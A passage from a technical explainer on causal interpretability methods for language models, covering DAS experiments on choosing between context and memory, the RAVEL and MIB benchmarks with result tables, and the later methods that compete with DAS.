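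They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and then looked for where it processes the instruction. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token from a run with one instruction into a run with the other was enough to switch the answer. The answers seemed to enter the hidden state later, around layer 24. This is consistent with the model first recording which source to use and then retrieving the corresponding answer.

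Next they used ordinary DAS to train a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16, on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. For the main tests, however, they removed the instruction from the prompt and wrote a fixed value along the direction, 6 for context and −6 for memory. They chose these values on separate validation data.

The score is *pair accuracy*, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives "London" with one setting and "Paris" with the other. An edit that always pushes towards the context would score zero.

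| Model | Pair accuracy with the direction set by hand |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned instruct model, where they found the direction | 83% (95% with written instructions) |
| Original instruct model, no examples in the prompt | 73% (well above its score with written instructions) |
| Base model with ten examples in the prompt | higher than the fine-tuned model's 83% |
| Base model, no examples | 0% |

The second row bears most directly on the objection that fine-tuning created the mechanism. Minder and colleagues trained the direction in a fine-tuned model, but it also controls the original model, which was never fine-tuned on the task. The base model's 0% is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because that model hasn't learned to follow instructions and may not attempt the question at all. The direction also worked poorly in a fine-tuned version of the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest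 the reason is that this model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model where they trained the direction.

The edit also worked on other kinds of questions, including arithmetic. For example, given the context "5 = 9", the answer to (5 + 1)/2 should be 5 using the context and 3 using memory. On these datasets, the edit did about as well as or better than written instructions.

Minder and colleagues found similar results in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B. They could not reuse the Llama direction, because a coordinate in one model family has no fixed meaning in another, so they trained a new direction for each model. Each new direction also worked in other models of the same family. These results suggest that different families have similar mechanisms.

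#### Values on unedited prompts

Minder and colleagues also measured the direction's values without any edit. Only models that did the task well tended to have clearly different values under the two instructions. The correlation between this gap and accuracy was 0.908.

They conclude that the subspace is "fundamental" and that different ways of teaching the task teach the model to set the subspace's value. The correlation supports this, but a misleading direction could show the same pattern, as the suspect direction in the three-unit network does.

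Transfer between the Llama models doesn't rule out a dormant pathway either, because they all descend from the same base model and could all have inherited it. The earlier experiment on layers 12 to 16, which copied entire attention outputs without training anything, is better evidence of use. It shows that the choice between context and memory passes through these layers, but not how closely the trained direction matches the one that later layers use.

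### Changing one attribute of a city

RAVEL, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, measures what else an edit changes, which transfer tests don't show. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. Its score averages two rates: *Cause*, how often the edit changes the target attribute, and *Iso* (for isolation), how often it leaves the others alone.

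Suppose the target attribute is a city's country, the base city is Paris and the source city is Tokyo. The edit should change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan, but not its answers for the city's language (French) or continent (Europe). On cities that weren't in the training data, the DAS subspace for country changed the country 83.8% of the time, but left other attributes alone only 30.1% of the time. Its score is the average of the two, about 57%.

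This is expected, because ordinary DAS training doesn't penalize side effects. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced *multi-task DAS*, which adds training pairs whose correct outcome is no change. Its country subspace had a Cause of 65.6% and an Iso of 82.7%, for a score of about 74%. Compared with ordinary DAS, Cause was 18 points lower and Iso was more than 50 points higher.

The table shows results for Llama-2 7B. The adversarial probe is trained to find the subspace whose removal most hurts a classifier. The masking method selects individual neurons by training on the same interventions as DAS.

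| Method | Country: Cause | Country: Iso | All types, new entities | All types, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | – | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 58.6% | 36.3% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0% | 40.4% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Probe | 55.8% | 38.2% | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | 70.6% | 44.8% | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 73.0% | 58.6% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
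| Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The table lacks the baseline needed to interpret these scores. An edit that does nothing has a near-perfect Iso and a Cause near zero. Llama-2 7B answers about 95% of the unedited questions correctly, so doing nothing would score roughly 48%. Compared with that baseline, the sparse autoencoder and the probe gained almost nothing on new entities, and DAS gained about 8 points.

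In the breakdown by attribute, the autoencoder's features for a city's language left other attributes intact 91.8% of the time but changed the language only 5.0% of the time. Multi-task DAS had the same problem with verbs, changing the past tense of new verbs only 1.2% of the time. Its good average comes mostly from cities, Nobel laureates and objects, so it does not separate attributes in general.

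The autoencoder also has some handicaps. It doesn't rebuild the hidden state exactly, so its edits introduce errors, and Huang and colleagues chose its features with a linear classifier rather than by testing their effects.

#### Attributes that won't separate

Every method that used labels had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Five methods with different training objectives showed the same pattern, which suggests that it comes from the model rather than from DAS.

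Perhaps a model shouldn't separate all of these attributes, since a city's country determines its continent. If Llama works out the continent from the country, an edit that moves Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia, but RAVEL would count that as a mistake. A low Iso can therefore mean either that the edit was imprecise or that the model draws sensible inferences from the change.

Separation also depends on depth. For the country subspace of multi-task DAS, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. In the early layers, the subspaces didn't work on new cities at all.

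High scores on both measures rule out the simplest rival explanation, that the edit copies everything about the source city. They don't rule out a dormant pathway, since writing to neuron 4 in the four-neuron network was selective too. Multi-task DAS also trains directly for isolation, which it might achieve by finding either the model's own variable for country or a combination of directions whose side effects happen to cancel. Testing on new cities makes the second explanation less likely but can't exclude it.

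### MIB and its shared task

MIB extends this kind of comparison to more tasks and models. In one of its two tracks, researchers submit a location in the model and an alignment map, which MIB calls a *featurizer*, and the benchmark scores them with interchange interventions. The tasks include RAVEL and a set of multiple-choice questions in which the variable is the position of the right answer.

When Mueller and colleagues released MIB in April 2025, DAS performed best on this track, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. These results are consistent with RAVEL's, and the same caution applies, since DAS trains on the kind of intervention that the benchmark uses to score methods.

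DAS has since faced stronger competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a contest based on MIB, reports substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear functions or small neural networks during training. The dilemma that Sutter and colleagues described makes these gains hard to interpret. The model may store the variable non-linearly, which DAS would miss, or the featurizer may compute part of the variable itself.

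*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes MFA, a method that avoids some of this problem by learning its features without labels. MFA models the local geometry of hidden states. On MIB's multiple-choice and RAVEL tasks, it consistently beat the other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with the supervised ones. Labels are still used to train a mask that selects which of MFA's components to swap. But the mask can only choose among components learned without task labels, so it has much less freedom than DAS to fit a direction to the objective. If MFA's components match DAS subspaces for the same variable, that would be better evidence for those subspaces than another high score from DAS.
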